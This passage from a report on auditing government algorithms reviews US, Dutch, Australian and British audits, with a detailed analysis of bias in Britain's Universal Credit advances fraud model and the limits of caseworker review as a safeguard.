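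Some of the weakness lies in the central guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the Office of Management and Budget's instructions with ten privacy challenges that a panel of 12 experts identified. The instructions gave direction on improving staff skills and on expanding the use of AI with privacy protections, but did not fully address the other eight challenges. They also did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider in their policies. An official who has to describe a tool's effects on privacy therefore gets little help deciding what to look for, and two agencies could assess the same tool very differently.

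GAO made two recommendations, and the budget office did not comment on the draft. Better guidance might improve impact assessments, but GAO compared documents with a list of challenges. It did not measure how often agencies exposed people's data or whether existing assessments prevented any leaks.

These reviews show that agencies omitted tools from their lists, classified similar tools differently and lacked ways to trace mistakes. To find out whether the practices reduce harm, inspectors would also have to recheck cases, as the health department's inspector general did with a sample of Medicare Advantage denials. At ICE, they could take a random sample of ELITE leads, including ones that officers had rejected, and check them against where the people lived. Comparing the errors before and after officers' review would show how many wrong visits the review had prevented.

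### A new power to waive the rules

A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 could make the department's safeguards easier to remove. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour.

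Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so the officer still has to follow the budget office's conditions when waiving a minimum practice. But the department's own bans go beyond the minimum practices. Bowman told Wilkinson that the officer could lift one of these bans without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without an expiry date, and without telling Congress or the public.

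## What audit offices in other countries found when they tested algorithms

Audit offices in the Netherlands, Australia and Britain have found government algorithms that failed basic requirements, lacked an assessment or treated some groups worse than others. None of their reports clearly led an agency to withdraw a system. Britain's benefits department came closest to a correction when it promised to retrain a fraud model after its own figures showed that the model flagged older people and foreigners too often.

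### Testing a system and checking its documents

Auditors can check whether an agency has an impact assessment, a named owner and a bias test on file, or they can use the system's data and code to test what it does to people. If the file on a fraud model contains a favourable bias test from before launch, an auditor could still test the model itself by running it on 10,000 recent claims and comparing how often it flags each group. She would then investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims to see which were fraudulent. Investigating claims costs the most, but it is the only step that shows whether the people flagged had cheated.

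Outsiders rarely get the access they need to test a government algorithm. Lighthouse Reports, one of the news organisations that investigated Amsterdam's Smart Check, spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of a risk-scoring system. It obtained all three for a model in Rotterdam, and could then examine every input and measure how the model treated different groups. Audit offices usually have a legal right to see such material, but they need staff who can run a model as well as check accounts.

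### Nine Dutch algorithms and a survey of 433 systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit began by building a framework for finding weaknesses in how agencies use algorithms, because the government had no list of basic requirements. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it published the framework and concluded that agencies put the government's interests ahead of citizens' and paid little attention to ethics. The auditors wanted people to be able to understand an algorithm and to know where to object.

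The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine algorithms, and six failed (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The nine ranged from simple tools, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address, to software that partly automates decisions on housing benefit. The auditors warned in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that careless use can lead to discrimination, leave people's data insecure or deprive them of something they are entitled to. They chose the nine through a risk analysis, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

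This test also does not measure how often an algorithm makes wrong decisions. An algorithm could fail because of poor protection against intruders even if it sent every fine to the right address, and meeting every requirement would not rule out mistakes.

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit covered far more systems in much less depth, by asking 70 government organisations about their AI. The organisations reported 433 systems they were using or had used, and said they had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of them (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). The government did not know whether many of the systems worked as intended.

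The experimental status of 167 systems might excuse some of the missing assessments, but not all of them. Even if the organisations assessed none of those 167, they must also have left about 50 others unassessed. Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, appeared in the public algorithm register. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 120 systems were in regular use, so even if all 22 were among them, fewer than one in five of the systems in regular use were listed.

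The auditors also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. American agencies have the same incentive, since a lower category means less work. A survey cannot show how often organisations understate the risk, because they answer the questions themselves. To find out, someone would have to check what a sample of the systems classified as low risk do.

### Missing ethics assessments at the Australian tax office

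The Australian Taxation Office had 43 of its own AI models in use in May 2024. The Australian National Audit Office found that in August 2024, 74% of the tax office's models in use, or about 32, had no completed data ethics assessment. It published the audit in February 2025, less than two years after the inquiry into Robodebt, the welfare scheme that had misused the tax office's income figures.

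A model without an ethics assessment may still be accurate and fair, but the tax office has less reason to believe that it is, and a taxpayer whom the model wrongly singles out has no assessment to cite.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) contains seven recommendations on governance, risk management, evaluation and record-keeping. The tax office accepted all seven on the day of publication, according to its statement *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025). It was already adapting its rules for AI and adding new ones. These changes concern how the office manages its models, but they could also improve the models if staff find and fix faults while completing the missing assessments. The audit office has since listed a possible further audit in its *Data governance in the Australian Taxation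 Office*. That audit would be most useful if the auditors counted the models the tax office had changed as well as the assessments it had finished.

### Britain's benefit fraud model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot pay their bills before their first payment arrives can ask for an advance. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. A caseworker then approves or rejects each one.

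UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes an earlier National Audit Office report, which noted some evidence that a machine learning model used by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was biased towards selecting older claimants. Campaigners later obtained the department's internal analysis through a freedom-of-information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the model's effects. The department then agreed to publish its analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias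 in its automated systems says committee*.

The Department for Work and Pensions published the results in July 2025 in *Universal Credit Advances Model*. In the table, 1 means that the outcome was equally likely for a group and its comparison group, and 2 means that it was twice as likely for the group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood that the model flagged a request | Likelihood that staff rejected a flagged request |
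|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group is based on only 0.1% of the data, so the figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more useful. The model flagged them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to find a reason to reject them.

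Flags were about as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but a group flagged at a higher rate still has more of its requests checked needlessly. Suppose each group makes 1,000 requests, the model flags 50 from UK nationals and 114 from non-UK nationals, and staff clear 80% of the flags in both groups. The department would have needlessly checked 40 requests from UK nationals and about 91 from non-UK nationals.

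The department also judged the model's results for some groups too leniently. It counted a result as good if both figures were above 1 or both were below 1, so the result for couples passed. Multiplying the two figures shows that couples' requests were flagged and then rejected only about a fifth as often as single people's. The model flagged couples 83% as often, so by this measure it checked too many of them as well. Requests from people who reported an illness were also flagged and then rejected about a fifth as often as those from their comparison group, although the model flagged them 37% as often.

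Race and sex are missing from the table because the department could test only age, one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered the department's equality questions for it to test the others.

### Does the caseworker limit the harm?

The department decided to keep using the model while retraining it. It called the caseworker "the ultimate safeguard", because the model never rejects anyone. A rejected applicant can ask again, and a rejection does not decide the underlying benefit claim. When staff approved a flagged request, the median wait for payment was one day, while unflagged requests were usually paid the same day.

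The department's review is better organised than those in most of the systems described so far. Caseworkers do not see the model's score and are not told that a model chose the case. The department also mixes in requests that the model rated as low risk. This should reduce automation bias, because caseworkers cannot defer to a score they have not seen. The results also suggest that caseworkers judge the evidence for themselves, because they rejected flagged requests 42% less often when the requests came from people aged 55 to 65 than when they came from people aged 35 to 44.

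However, the evidence does not show how often caseworkers are right. The department counts a flag as correct if a caseworker rejected the request, even if the applicant was honest and the rejection was wrong. To find those mistakes, someone who did not know the first decision would have to check the rejected requests again.

It is also unclear how many honest people the model flags. The department says the model is about three times as effective as choosing requests at random, but most of the requests it flags could still be honest. If 5% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, 15% of flagged ones would be, and the other 85% would come from honest people. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top official, reports that staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests in three years. If those were 15% of all flagged requests, staff would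 have made about 40,000 needless checks. The real number could be much higher or lower, and Schofield acknowledges that the department has no random checking programme to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests.

Caseworkers also cannot undo the check. Applicants ask for advances because they are short of money, so a day's delay harms them more than it would most people. Up to half of those whom staff cleared may have waited longer than the median, and some applicants have to supply more evidence. Even if every caseworker decides correctly, these burdens fall more often on the groups that the model flags too often.

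At a hearing recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Neil Couling, the department's director general for services and fraud, explained that the model picked out older people because it treats pensioners' claims for Universal Credit as unusual. Pensioners cannot normally claim the benefit unless they have a younger partner. The MP Sarah Olney pointed out that the problem began at age 45. Couling replied that pensioners' partners can be much younger. That may explain some of the problem, but the department has not published figures showing how much.

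Couling had also renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment". He argued that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for example by pretending to be disabled to get more money. This is a reasonable warning against treating disparities as proof of discrimination, but it fits this model poorly, because the model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than it flagged others.

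The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, saw classified information and was satisfied that the model does not use nationality, according to its report *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). That rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but not every form. Amsterdam's developers also left nationality out of Smart Check, and its first version still wrongly flagged foreigners more often.

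British departments are also expected to publish descriptions of their algorithms using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Department for Work and Pensions' record for this model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the model's name and version. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* accuses the department of refusing to meet its publication duties, and says the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The word "directly" matters because the advances model refers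 requests to a caseworker first.

The department now relies on the same safeguard in a much larger programme. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports a trial in which AI helps choose existing claims for review and staff make every decision. The programme reviewed about 900,000 claims in a year, so even a small bias in selection could affect many people. Better selection could also spare people unnecessary reviews, since staff found errors in only 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25.

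### What changed after the audits

| Audit | What the auditors examined | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, May 2022 | Nine algorithms, against basic requirements | One agency had already stopped using an algorithm when the report came out |
| Netherlands, October 2024 | Agencies' answers about 433 systems | The minister responsible answered parliament's questions three weeks later |
| Australia, February 2025 | How the tax office governs its models | The office accepted seven recommendations the same day |
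| Britain, October 2025 | The department's fraud controls, including its published fairness analysis | Retraining, promised in July 2025, was still under way in December |

The minister's reply in the second row comes from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024). Agencies responded quickly when they only had to answer questions or accept recommendations, but they took longer to change a model. The British department had known about possible bias against older people well before it promised to retrain its model.

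The British case also shows how outcome data can help. Engineers can see what to fix when they learn that older applicants are flagged nearly three times as often and rejected less often, whereas a count of 32 models without assessments helps managers complete the missing forms. The MPs and campaigners who pressed for publication deserve part of the credit for the promise to retrain. Three months later, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reported that the model was flagging some groups too often, but it mainly judged value for money and encouraged the department to keep testing new technology.

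The department could have switched the model off while it worked on a better one. The direct savings were small, at an estimated £4.4 million in about three years, or roughly £1.5 million a year, while the department paid out £800 million in advances in 2024–25. Pausing the model might also have encouraged more fraud, so the full cost of a pause is uncertain. In July 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent the committee a new effectiveness assessment. Retraining will have worked if the model flags fewer honest people in the affected groups without missing much more fraud.

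Switching a system off does not always reduce harm. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off the algorithm it had used to assess applications for personal budgets. The Dutch auditors warned that its staff would have to do more work by hand and would receive fewer alerts about possible misuse.
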